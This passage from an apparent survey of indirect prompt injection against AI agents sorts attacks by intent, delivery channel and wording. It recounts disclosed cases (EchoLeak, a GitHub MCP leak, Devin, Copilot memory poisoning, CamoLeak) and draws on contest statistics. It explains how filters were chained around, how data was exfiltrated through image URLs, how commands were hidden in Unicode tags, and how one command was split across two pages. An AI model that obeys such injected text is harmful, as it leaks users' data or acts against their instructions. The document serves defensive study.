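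The line between attack and defence is also unclear. Sewani describes hidden text on a website claiming that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. He labels this denial of service and deception. Khodayari and colleagues would probably classify it as data protection, which they consider defensive. The person who hid the text may well own the copyright. Unit 42 grades such cases as either low ("benign anti-scraping") or medium ("AI access restriction"), although a user whose agent refuses to read a page would hardly notice the difference.

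A harmless command may also have a serious purpose. Sewani suggests that one of his ten examples, which only makes the agent produce unrelated text, could be a test to find AI systems that obey hidden instructions before a more damaging attack. He found the same wording on several sites and takes this as a sign of organised tooling. But Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95 percent of their injections, and most of the common ones ask for nonsense or an essay. Reused wording may mean only that website owners copy from one another.

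All these labels are inferences, because researchers can read a command but usually can't ask its author why he wrote it. They can record the requested action more reliably than the motive, so a motive such as fraud, protest or amusement should be a separate, more tentative entry.

### Attempts and successes

Unit 42, Google and Sewani describe commands on web pages, but none documents an agent in ordinary use carrying one out. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but he gives no evidence of a payment, a deleted file or a stolen key. Google thought its example of a destructive command was unlikely to succeed.

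Unit 42's most elaborate find was a page selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's operators had hidden 24 injections in it in various ways, apparently to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 presents this as the first such attack observed on a live page, but it knew of no confirmed case of the method working against a deployed ad-checking system.

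A search of web pages couldn't show that an attack had succeeded. The evidence would be in an agent's logs or on a bank statement, and a victim might not connect the loss with a page the agent had read. The lack of confirmed losses is therefore only weak evidence that none have occurred.

Laboratory tests give a rough idea of how dangerous existing commands are. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected command in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Another 654 runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so they don't measure resistance. The models were also only asked to summarise, and had no tools to pay anyone or delete anything.

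In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that did have tools. The researchers, several of them at the AI search company Perplexity, collected pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the injections unchanged and replaced private details in the surrounding text. Across seven models, the original injections succeeded in 0.49 to 4.00 percent of 1,024 tasks.

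The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 30.66 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95.41 percent against Kimi K2, the least resistant. An attacker who posts a page and waits doesn't get this feedback, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But they show that existing injections have low success rates in large part because they are poorly made, and that a motivated attacker could do much better.

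### What a defender can learn from intent

The attacker's intent determines how much is at stake. A success rate of 0.5 percent, or once in 200 visits to a hostile page, is about the lowest that Chen and colleagues measured for unchanged injections. That rate may be acceptable if the injection only makes the agent print random numbers, which would mildly annoy its users. If the injection makes the agent send 5,000 dollars, the same rate means an average loss of 25 dollars per visit, which may be ruinous.

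Developers can also use the attacker's intent to decide which tools to restrict. The invoice agent needs only the file reader to write a summary, so the developer can remove the payment tool for that task. An agent that can't run commands can't delete a server's files, and one that can't send anything to outsiders is much less useful for stealing data.

This doesn't help with promotion or favourable verdicts, because the attacker misuses the same ability the user needs. An agent that compares shoes must be able to recommend a pair, and an ad reviewer must be able to approve an advertisement. A firm can have a person check the result, but then it loses part of the saving that led it to use the agent.

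Attacks with these intents also succeeded most often in Chen and colleagues' tests. The researchers separated goals that only required a false or altered answer from goals that required a change in an application, such as a new message or a modified file. After revision, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57 percent of the answer-only cases and 7.90 percent of the others. For GPT-5.5 the rates were 81.43 and 28.52 percent. Kimi K2 was about equally vulnerable to both, at 97.00 and 91.41 percent. Part of the gap may exist because changing an application takes more steps, which gives the agent more chances to fail. Still, a defender who concentrates on dangerous tools would miss the answer-only attacks, which succeed more often.

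An agent that pays invoices can't do its job without a payment tool, and the label "unauthorised transaction" is too coarse to help in choosing another defence. It covers both an extra payment the user never requested and a requested payment that goes to the wrong account. A rule against unrequested payments would stop only the first. The label can even cover an attack on an agent that has no payment tool, since Unit 42 includes commands that send users to fraudulent payment links. The agent only has to display the link, and the user makes the payment herself.

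Knowing the attacker's intent also doesn't tell a defender where to look for the command or how likely an agent is to obey it. The demand for 5,000 dollars was in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display, while the praise for the betting site was visible in the footer. A scanner that read only visible text would have caught the advertising and missed the attempted theft.

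## How do injected commands reach the agent?

The attacker who demanded 5,000 dollars on a web page could have put the same demand in an email or a tool description. *Delivery* covers all his choices about how the text reaches the model. He picks a channel, which largely determines whether the system trusts the text. He can leave the text visible or hide it with techniques like those Unit 42 catalogued. He can send it whole or in parts, and it can take effect immediately, when some condition is met, or in a later session.

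Researchers have demonstrated attacks on commercial products that differ in each of these respects. These demonstrations show that each route could be used, but not that criminals used it.

### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally report a fault in a public repository by posting an "issue". The agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), was Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application. It reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

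The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository for a Pac-Man game, and one issue contained the injected command. The agent opened the user's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the game's code that anyone could read. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The attacker only had to post an issue and find a victim whose agent could read both the public and the private repositories.

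Every tool in this attack was genuine, and GitHub's connector returned exactly what GitHub had stored, so checking the tools' authenticity would not have revealed a problem. The agent needed to consider who had written the issue.

Claude's desktop application asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that the problem had no obvious fix. GitHub can't fix it alone by patching its server, because other tasks have legitimate reasons to read a private repository. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, suggested limiting the agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop a user from moving code between two of her own projects.

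### An email that waits for a question

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, searches the user's emails, files and chats before it answers a question, and adds only the related passages to its context. An attacker who sends an email must therefore also get Copilot to retrieve it.

Researchers at the security company Aim injected commands into Copilot by email, in an attack they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) explains the steps in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. When the user asked an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieved a passage from the attacker's email. Following the command in that passage, Copilot wrote the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The user's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

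Microsoft had several safeguards against this. One filter looked for injections, another removed outside links, and the browser would load images only from approved sites. The researchers worded the email so that the first filter missed it, and used a link format that the second didn't recognise. They then sent the image request through an approved Microsoft Teams address that fetches outside content. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* also describes the attack as a chain of bypasses starting with a single email. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to click a link, but she did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email.

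To explain how an attacker can make retrieval more likely, Ravia assumes a common search method, since Microsoft has not published Copilot's. A program called an encoder converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *e*, and the system retrieves the passages with the highest similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

A short email produces one list *e*, which is close to only a few questions. If the attacker sends a long email that the system splits into *k* passages, he gets *k* chances, and the best match counts:

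$$\max_{1 \le i \le k} \text{sim}(q, e_i)$$

The researchers therefore repeated the command in many sections of one email, each presented as guidance on a different office topic. Copilot retrieved the command for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no retrieval rate. The attacker needed the victim's email address, a server to receive the data and a rough idea of what office workers ask about. The email could come from any address.

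Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

Ravia argues that a filter for suspicious wording is the wrong main defence, because the email could pass for instructions to its human recipient. The clearer warning sign was that text from outside the company caused the model to use data from inside it. He proposes calling this an "LLM scope violation". He compares the term to "stack overflow", a subtype of the software flaw buffer overflow, and says that naming the subtype helped programmers develop a specific protection against it. His company sells protection against scope violations, but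 the distinction is still useful because a system can record where a passage came from more reliably than it can judge the author's intent.

### Invisible text in a trusted file

A skill is a file of written instructions that a user installs so an agent can do a particular kind of job. Unlike an invoice, a skill is useful only if the agent follows the instructions in it. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes skill documents as working like an executable part of the prompt.

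In *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes altering a skill on good security practice from OpenAI's curated collection. He added a command in Unicode tag characters, which don't appear on the screen but can be read by some models. When the user invoked the skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent printed a test phrase and ran a command that downloaded and executed a program from the internet. It didn't ask for permission because automatic approval of such commands was switched on.

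An attacker would have to persuade someone to install the altered file, and reading it carefully wouldn't protect the victim because its visible text is unchanged. ramimac.me's *Spooky Skills* quotes Anthropic's advice to use skills only from trusted sources. The advice is sensible but helps only if the user has the version the source published.

When Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic intended this as a permanent fix, and he found no such protection for skills on the claude.ai website. He also scanned OpenAI's collection and a public skill library, and found some invisible characters but no hidden commands.

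Whether text is hidden depends on how a person views it. *When Skills Lie* used an HTML comment, a note in a file's code that doesn't appear on the formatted page. A reviewer who opens the raw file can see the comment but not the tag characters. A program that checks every character code can find both. The comment influenced the models' behaviour, but a system prompt that forbade sensitive actions stopped the malicious tool calls.

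A command's position within a skill also matters. According to Embrace The Red, the agent loads a skill's name and short description into the system prompt from the start, but loads the detailed instructions only when the skill is in use. A command in the description can therefore affect tasks even when nobody has invoked the skill. Rehberger triggered tools this way, but less reliably.

### Half a command on each page

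Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, has a tool that makes a program on its own machine reachable from the internet so that users can try a website it has built. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* described how two web pages could cause this tool to leak data.

The user had asked Devin to look at websites or investigate a GitHub issue. The command on the first page made Devin start a web server that served all the files on its machine, and then visit a second page. The command on the second page made Devin open the server to the internet and send its address to the attacker, who could then read the files. The attacker needed to control both pages and get Devin to visit the first.

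Devin refused Rehberger's earlier attempts and complied only after he split the command. He gives no success rates and didn't compare otherwise identical versions, so the case is evidence that splitting can work, but not of how much it helps. Splitting might help because each half can look like ordinary work. Programmers often start a local web server, and Devin's makers gave it a tool for sharing one, so a filter that inspects each page separately may classify each half as harmless. Chang and colleagues point out that detecting such an attack may require a defence to connect information from several sources and remember it between steps.

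A second page also lets the attacker change goals after delivering the first text. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks in which the agent fetches new commands from the internet while it works. A scan of the first text won't reveal these commands.

Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer his later questions about a fix, and he published more than 120 days after his report. He had recommended that users approve such actions outside the chat, through a step that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

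### Commands that stay in memory

Some agents keep notes about a user between conversations. If an attacker can add a rule to these notes, the rule keeps working after the user has closed or deleted the document that delivered it.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, from May 2026, describes an injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Copilot wrote a normal one, then asked whether it had been helpful. Either answer, yes or no, triggered a command in the document that made Copilot save the attacker's rule in its memory. When the user mentioned a password in a later conversation, Copilot created a small web page that loaded a font from the attacker's server, with the password in the font's URL.

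The attacker needed the victim to open his document in Copilot, answer a routine question and later mention a secret, but he didn't need to know when she would do so. Waiting for her reply made the attack more reliable, and Rehberger writes that such delays sometimes also get around controls that check for the user's intent. Here the victim sent a message just before the memory changed, without knowing what her message would do.

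An attack that takes effect only under a certain condition is also harder to find in testing. Chang and colleagues note that some defences run the agent on a substitute task to see whether outside text changes its behaviour. If an invoice contains a command that applies only when the user asks the agent to pay it, testing the agent with a request for a summary will not reveal the attack.

Copilot displayed "Memory updated" in small type when it saved a note. But according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory left no entries in the audit log, so an administrator would have had trouble identifying which users had the attacker's rule. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed in December 2025 and blocked the leak through fonts on 5 March 2026.

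These flaws have the identifier CVE-2026-24299. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists no known exploitation and a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, although Microsoft labels the flaws "critical". The score assumes a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity, meaning no unauthorised change to data. This reasonably describes a leaked password but leaves out the false memory, which Embrace The Red regards as damaging the integrity of every later conversation.

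Fixing one route into memory didn't close the others. In December 2025 Microsoft also reported a fix for similar memory attacks on the consumer version of Copilot. That month, the security company Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch, another attack on that version, in which a web page added rules to memory when the user asked for a summary. The United Nations University reports that the rules remained after users changed their passwords, signed out or switched to a new device. Microsoft patched the flaw on 18 August 2026.

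An attack can also persist outside the agent's own memory. Schneier on Security gives the example of a malicious email that stays in the user's archive and takes effect every time the agent summarises past emails. Clearing the agent's memory wouldn't stop this attack.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

The supplier of a tool writes the tool's description, which usually stays in the model's context for the whole task. In tool poisoning, the attacker uses this description, sometimes together with text planted elsewhere, to influence which tools the agent chooses.

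Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, tested whether this works over a long task. Their malicious tool posed as a translator, and its description directed the agent to use it whenever a particular piece of garbled text appeared. The researchers define an attack as ε-persistent if

$$P(a_t = T_m \mid C_t) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every round } t \text{ in which } \phi(C_t) = 1$$

Here $C_t$ is the context in round *t*, $a_t$ is the agent's tool call, $T_m$ is the malicious tool, and φ equals 1 when the garbled text is present. ε therefore depends on the round in which the attack works worst, which matters because an attacker usually can't choose when the agent will come across the text.

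In the first experiment, the researchers put the garbled text into a tool's output at different points in a 20-round task and ran each version 20 times. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, ignored the malicious tool from the start. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes used it in early rounds but almost never later. When the researchers started the small model's reasoning with a phrase about the garbled text, ε rose from 0 to about 0.9. The small model could evidently follow the malicious tool's description, but it didn't connect that description with the garbled text unprompted.

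An attacker can't write the model's reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to find garbled strings that would lead the model to produce a similar phrase itself. They tested these strings in seven scenarios, including web research and film recommendations. The published percentages imply 52 runs per method for each model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, plain poisoning worked in about 8 percent of runs and the optimised strings in 75 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 73 and 90 percent, so plain poisoning was already a serious threat to that model. Each scenario had only five to nine runs, so differences within one scenario mean little. A run counted as a success if the agent called the malicious tool, whether or not the call caused harm.

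The user must connect the attacker's tool, and the attacker must know the general kind of task and which other tools are available. He doesn't need to know the exact request or the model. Zhou and colleagues report that garbled strings developed on the two small models also worked against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In this version, the attacker must also get a genuine tool to return the garbled string. In another version, contradictory information in ordinary tool results triggers the attack, so the attacker needs to control only his tool's description. That version transferred less well to other models.

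### One command, several checks

The attacker's knowledge matters even when delivery is easy. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, a memo claimed that a tool needed a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. To write such a memo, an attacker must know roughly how the workflow operates and which fields the tool accepts, which can often be learned from public documentation. Across five model configurations, the agent disclosed protected data in 20.8 to 75 percent of sessions. Of the 90 sessions with an explicit privacy restriction, 40 still ended in a disclosure. The researchers put the memo directly into the prompt, so these rates apply only when an attacker has already managed to get the memo to the agent.

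The table lists the main requirements and a suitable check for each channel. An attacker who uses memory or another agent usually has to get in through a different channel first. For example, Embrace The Red notes that an agent able to create files can write a new skill and make it available to other agents.

| Channel | What the attacker must control | What he must know or guess | A suitable check |
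|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A page or a comment on it | Which pages the agent will visit | Inspect everything the agent receives, including text the browser doesn't display |
| Email | An account that can write to the victim | Which questions will retrieve the email | Keep text from outside senders from directing the use of internal data |
| Document | A file that the user opens or the agent retrieves | The task and, for some attacks, the tool's fields | Check whether the task permits each value in a tool call |
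| Result from a genuine tool | A record the tool returns | Which records the user will ask about | Identify the author of the record as well as the tool |
| Tool description | A tool that the user connects | The kind of task and the other tools | Review the description before connecting the tool and after every change |
| Skill | A file that the user installs | Which skills the user wants | Compare the file with the publisher's version and scan for invisible characters |
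| Memory | Another channel through which to add the entry | What the user will do later | Record where each entry came from and ask the user before saving it |
| Another agent | Something that agent reads or writes | How the agents share work | Keep track of the original source when text passes between agents |

Suppose an attacker wants the invoice agent to pay 4,800 euros to his account. If he puts the command in an invoice, the firm can stop it with a rule that text from suppliers may never start a payment. That rule would miss the same command in an installed skill, because the firm chose the skill and wants the agent to follow it. To stop the command in a skill, the firm needs to check the file before installing it or require approval for every payment.

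Blocking the supplier's next invoice won't help either if the agent has already saved the command in its memory. Chang and colleagues warn that a stored rule may return to the context as trusted guidance even though it came from an untrusted source. A system that labels the entry "memory" without recording that it came from an invoice in effect gives the supplier's text more authority. The firm would have to find and delete the entry, which is difficult without a log of what the agent saved and when.

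## How are injected commands worded to win compliance?

A supplier who puts a demand for 4,800 euros in an invoice can state it plainly, claim that the firm's director approved the payment, format the demand like a system message or write it in code. Damianakis and Psounis call this choice *construction*, which covers everything about an injected text except what it asks for and how it arrives. Their classification, PIAtlas, sorts constructions into six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 131 narrower forms.

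An attacker can change a command's construction without changing its intent or delivery. They can use text that imitates a system notice to request a payment or a poem, and can send it by email or place it on a web page. The line between construction and delivery is less clear when the text is hidden. Damianakis and Psounis classify a command in an HTML comment under delivery, because the model still receives ordinary words, but one in invisible Unicode characters under construction, because the characters themselves have changed. The skill file that Embrace The Red altered with such characters therefore needs an entry under both construction and delivery.

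### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text the attacker could change to make a model comply, rather than starting by sorting known attacks. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class of attack. The six decisions are a simplified account of behaviour, and nobody has located them inside a model.

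**Manipulation of the instruction** concerns the wording of the command itself. The attacker can tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, mark the new one as important, repeat it, or present it as a routine step in the user's task. A plain command also belongs to this class. These attacks can work because training teaches models to follow instructions but only weakly teaches them to tell trusted instructions from other text. Developers respond by training models to rank instructions by the authority of their source, or by using detectors that check whether the model's task has changed after it reads outside text.

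**Faked source structure** makes an injected command appear to come from a source with more authority. The command can imitate a role marker, a tool's result or an earlier turn in which the assistant agreed. Models learn in training to rely on the format of a conversation, so text that copies the format can gain its authority. Defences against it separate or mark outside text so that it can't pass for part of the conversation's structure.

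In **obfuscation**, the attacker disguises a command without changing its meaning by encoding it, misspelling it, translating it, splitting it into pieces or replacing its key words with unusual synonyms. Filters and safety training mostly cover plain English, but the model can often read the altered version too. A defender can decode and normalise text before inspecting it, or flag strings that are statistically unlikely in ordinary writing.

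**Social engineering** gives the model a reason to comply, such as a superior's approval, a deadline, an appeal for sympathy or a promised reward. Models learn from human writing, in which such reasons often work, and later training makes them more helpful. Developers can train models to resist persuasion, but for payments it is safer to verify the claimed authority outside the prompt, because an invoice can't prove that the director approved it.

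**Scenario framing** replaces the situation in which the model judges the request. The injected text may tell the model that it is a different character, is playing a game or is acting in a simulation with no consequences. This can work because models are good at role-play and their trained behaviour is partly tied to the assistant role. Developers can defend against it by limiting the roles a model may adopt and training it to behave the same way in every scenario.

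**Constraints on the response** may require an agreeable opening or a fixed format, or forbid the model to refuse or to ask the user for confirmation. An agreeable opening can help the attack because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Developers can check the output with a classifier, reject answers that don't fit a set schema, or restrict who may supply the first words of a response.

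### One request, three labels

Suppose the supplier's invoice contains a request that the agent end its summary with the supplier's opening hours. This would do no harm, but the user didn't ask for it. If the invoice simply states the request, the text counts only as manipulation of the instruction. If the request appears under a heading that imitates a message from the agent's own software, the text also counts as faked source structure. If the writer also claims to be the firm's head accountant, the text counts as social engineering too. It then has three labels, although the request hasn't changed.

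Damianakis and Psounis label the shortest stretch of words that makes each change, so one text can carry several classes. In close cases, they count authority claimed through a tag or a format as faked structure, and the same claim in ordinary prose as social engineering. A person can apply this rule easily, but a model may not make the same distinction. Judging by Ye and colleagues' tests, a sentence that sounds like the user may change the apparent source, even though it counts as social engineering under the rule. Damianakis and Psounis say they would merge two classes if models turned out to handle them in a single decision, and faked structure and social engineering seem the most likely pair.

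### The collection and its labels

To find out which constructions occur in practice, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets and removed exact duplicates, leaving 444,498 attack instructions. About 94 percent of these come from public games and contests. They then labelled 8,663 texts: all 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 texts from the LLMail-Inject contest. Where possible, they replaced the attacker's request with a placeholder so that the labels would describe only the wording around it.

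The language model Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels or the texts' sources. The researchers measured agreement with

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of labels that both the model and Damianakis assigned, *FP* the number that only the model assigned, and *FN* the number that only Damianakis assigned. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques.

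These scores give credit for partial matches. The model and Damianakis chose exactly the same set of classes for 87 percent of the texts, but the same set of techniques for only 56 percent. This lower agreement is a drawback of finer categories. A blunt demand for money and one disguised as a routine bookkeeping step belong to the same class, so only the less reliable technique labels distinguish them.

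The check shows that a model can apply the rules much as one of their authors would. There was no second human annotator, so agreement between two outsiders was not tested. Good agreement on labels is also no evidence that the six decisions describe how models work.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether software could group the benchmark templates by how they were constructed, without using the labels. They converted each template into a list of numbers representing its rhetorical strategy and grouped similar lists together. With ten clusters, two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 98 percent of the time if they used the same techniques and 39 percent of the time if they didn't. Templates from different benchmarks that used the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for random pairs. Each benchmark's writing style evidently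 affected the grouping more than the techniques did. A detector trained on one benchmark's examples of social engineering may therefore miss another's.

### What the benchmarks contain

Common agent benchmarks use only two to four of the six classes. Damianakis and Psounis count a class as used if it appears in at least 5 percent of a benchmark's templates. By that count, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn each use four classes, while InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench each use two. None of these benchmarks contains a template with scenario framing.

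A benchmark can include four classes of wording and still have little variety. Obfuscation appears in about three of AgentDojo's 36 templates. Most of the others combine faked structure with social engineering, typically in a message written as if from the user and wrapped in a tag that labels it as a notice. A model that has learned to resist this pattern could score very well on AgentDojo and still follow a command framed as a game.

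Ninety-nine percent of the templates manipulate the instruction, but the figure is this high almost entirely because the definition counts a plain command. An attack with "two classes" is therefore usually a command plus one other device. At least 37 percent of the benchmark templates have no device besides the command.

### A contest against a defended assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which human attackers could learn from their failures. The contest simulated an email assistant that could search a mailbox and send messages. Participants wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address without the user asking for it. At the hardest of four levels, the email also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and include it in the message.

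The assistant ran on one of two models from 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers used four defences, separately and together: a classifier that screened the text, a second language model acting as judge, a detector for changes in the model's internal activations, and marking outside text with an instruction to the model not to obey it. Participants knew how the defences worked. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they learned which stages of the attack had succeeded, and they weren't penalised for failed attempts.

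Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, including 208,095 distinct texts. The best teams often imitated the special markers that separate speakers in a conversation. They also mixed languages, disguised characters and invented exchanges in which the assistant reported progress on its task. Of the two models, Phi-3 often followed direct instructions, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini needed wording that seemed to fit the user's task.

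Some successful emails looked like ordinary office mail. In one, a supposed colleague asked whether a confirmation had gone out yet, mentioned an angry boss and offered pizza and beer as thanks. Text classifiers have trouble with such messages because real work emails are full of instructions. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran two versions of the classifier on the first-phase emails that had triggered the sending tool, the versions caught 60 and 68 percent of them. The judge model, which could assess the instruction's purpose, caught 99.4 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of a sample of genuine business emails, while the classifier flagged none.

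### Contest wording and benchmark wording

The table shows how often Damianakis and Psounis found each class in the benchmark templates and in their sample from the contest's first phase. One benchmark, Agent Security Bench, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wordings with 400 tool names. The middle column excludes these 2,000, and its figures are approximate, derived from the published counts.

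| Class | All benchmark templates | Without Agent Security Bench | Contest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the instruction | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Faked source structure | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Constraints on the response | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence prefer the classes that benchmarks neglect. For faked structure and obfuscation, the difference is too large to be explained by labelling errors. When they corrected the contest figures using Damianakis's own labels, obfuscation fell from 69 to 63 percent, which is still far above its share in the benchmarks. The evidence for social engineering is much weaker. The gap is 37 or 38 points across all the templates but only about 15 without Agent Security Bench, so much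 of it comes from one repetitive benchmark.

The contest figures come from a sample that overrepresents partly successful attacks. It covers roughly the first half of the first-phase texts that the organisers had labelled, and that half includes every submission marked as having triggered the sending tool. Teams that submitted many variants of one idea also count many times. The defences probably account for much of the obfuscation, since participants who know that a filter will inspect their text have a reason to disguise it.

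All of this evidence concerns one email assistant and one main goal, getting it to send a message. Nobody in the contest tried to make an agent change an account number or approve a loan. Damianakis and Psounis call for their finding to be replicated on other data.

### Common wording is not always dangerous wording

Most attacks in the LLMail-Inject contest failed. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2 percent of distinct entries reached their goal across LLMail-Inject and another competition, in which participants tried to extract a secret. The share for LLMail-Inject alone was 1.4 percent. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who count every submission including repeats, report less than 1 percent for the first phase. A construction that appears in 69 percent of a sample like this may be common because it works or because many people tried it without success.

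The first phase also suggests a conflict between getting past a filter and persuading the model. The organisers recorded what the assistant would have done with emails that the defences caught:

| First-phase emails that reached the assistant | Number | Sent the right message to the right address |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 180,000 | 3,000 (1.7%) |
| Detected | 183,000 | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Emails that the defences caught were about seven times as likely to contain a working command as those that went undetected. Disguising a command may make it harder for the model to follow, and softening it may make it less persuasive. But some participants submitted harmless emails just to see how the defences reacted, which would lower the success rate of the undetected group, so the difference can't be attributed to disguise alone.

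A second contest provides success rates for different wordings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The contest covered 41 scenarios with agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it.

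The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four per attempt. The most successful was fake reasoning, in which the injected text imitates the model's own thoughts. It succeeded in 4.3 percent of attempts. Orders to stop thinking critically succeeded in 4.1 percent, and promises of reward or threats of punishment in 4.0 percent. Under Damianakis and Psounis's rules, these would fall roughly into three different classes, namely faked structure, constraints on the response and social engineering, respectively.

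The best strategy also had only a small advantage over the 3.2 percent success rate across all attempts. Success rates varied much more by model, from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could choose their targets and strategies, so these figures partly reflect which participants attacked each model and used each strategy. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, and Dziemian and colleagues don't know whether fake reasoning would work as well with it on.

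The ranking of strategies changed with the type of agent. Only one strategy, attaching a harmful command to a harmless one, was among the top three for more than one type. Even within a single strategy, some texts were far more effective than others, so a label for the strategy would not have revealed which attacks were strong. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded against the other models in 44 to 81 percent of cases. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

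Scenario framing appears in only 4 percent of the LLMail-Inject sample and in none of the four agent benchmarks above. Yet the attack that worked most widely in Dziemian and colleagues' contest used it, telling the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Sixty-three nearly identical versions succeeded, in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and against nine models. All 63 came from one participant, and the count excludes failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. A benchmark that omitted scenario framing because attackers seldom use it would miss this attack.

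Abdelnabi and colleagues provide better support for the view that current benchmarks are too narrow. After the contest, they replayed its attacks on models that had not taken part. OpenAI's GPT-5 made the unauthorised tool call in 22.8 percent of cases, compared with an attack success rate of 0.2 percent or less in earlier tests on agent benchmarks. Meta's SecAlign model failed in 32 percent of cases, compared with less than 5 percent on existing benchmarks such as AgentDojo. The tasks and the criteria for success also differed, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the way the attacks were constructed.

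The same researchers used a language model to extract 12 families of technique from successful contest entries and then write 500 new attacks based on them. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2, without any revision after failures. A list of constructions can therefore help produce new test cases. It is not yet known whether testers find more weaknesses by working through Damianakis and Psounis's six classes than by varying known attacks at random. Damianakis and Psounis say a controlled comparison would be needed to find out.

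### Thirteen incidents

Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 13 attacks on real products that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Only three of these attacks combined three classes, and none combined more, whereas about three quarters of the templates in the contest sample combined three or more. All 13 attacks manipulated the instruction, and five also faked structure. Social engineering, scenario framing and constraints on the response each appeared in two. Obfuscation, so common in the contest, appeared in one, or two if documented variants count.

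Several of these attacks used very simple wording. One attack on Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. Another used ordinary visible text on a web page to address ChatGPT by name and tell it where to go. EchoLeak did need careful wording to get past a filter, but it depended just as much on its delivery.

In CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's coding assistant, construction and delivery worked together. The attacker put the command in a comment that human reviewers couldn't see on the formatted page. The command required the assistant to answer only with images, one for each character of the stolen text, and each image request sent that character to the attacker. This constraint on the response worked only because the assistant's answer could load images. A filter for suspicious phrases might have stopped the command, while blocking the image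 requests would have stopped this leak whatever the command's wording.

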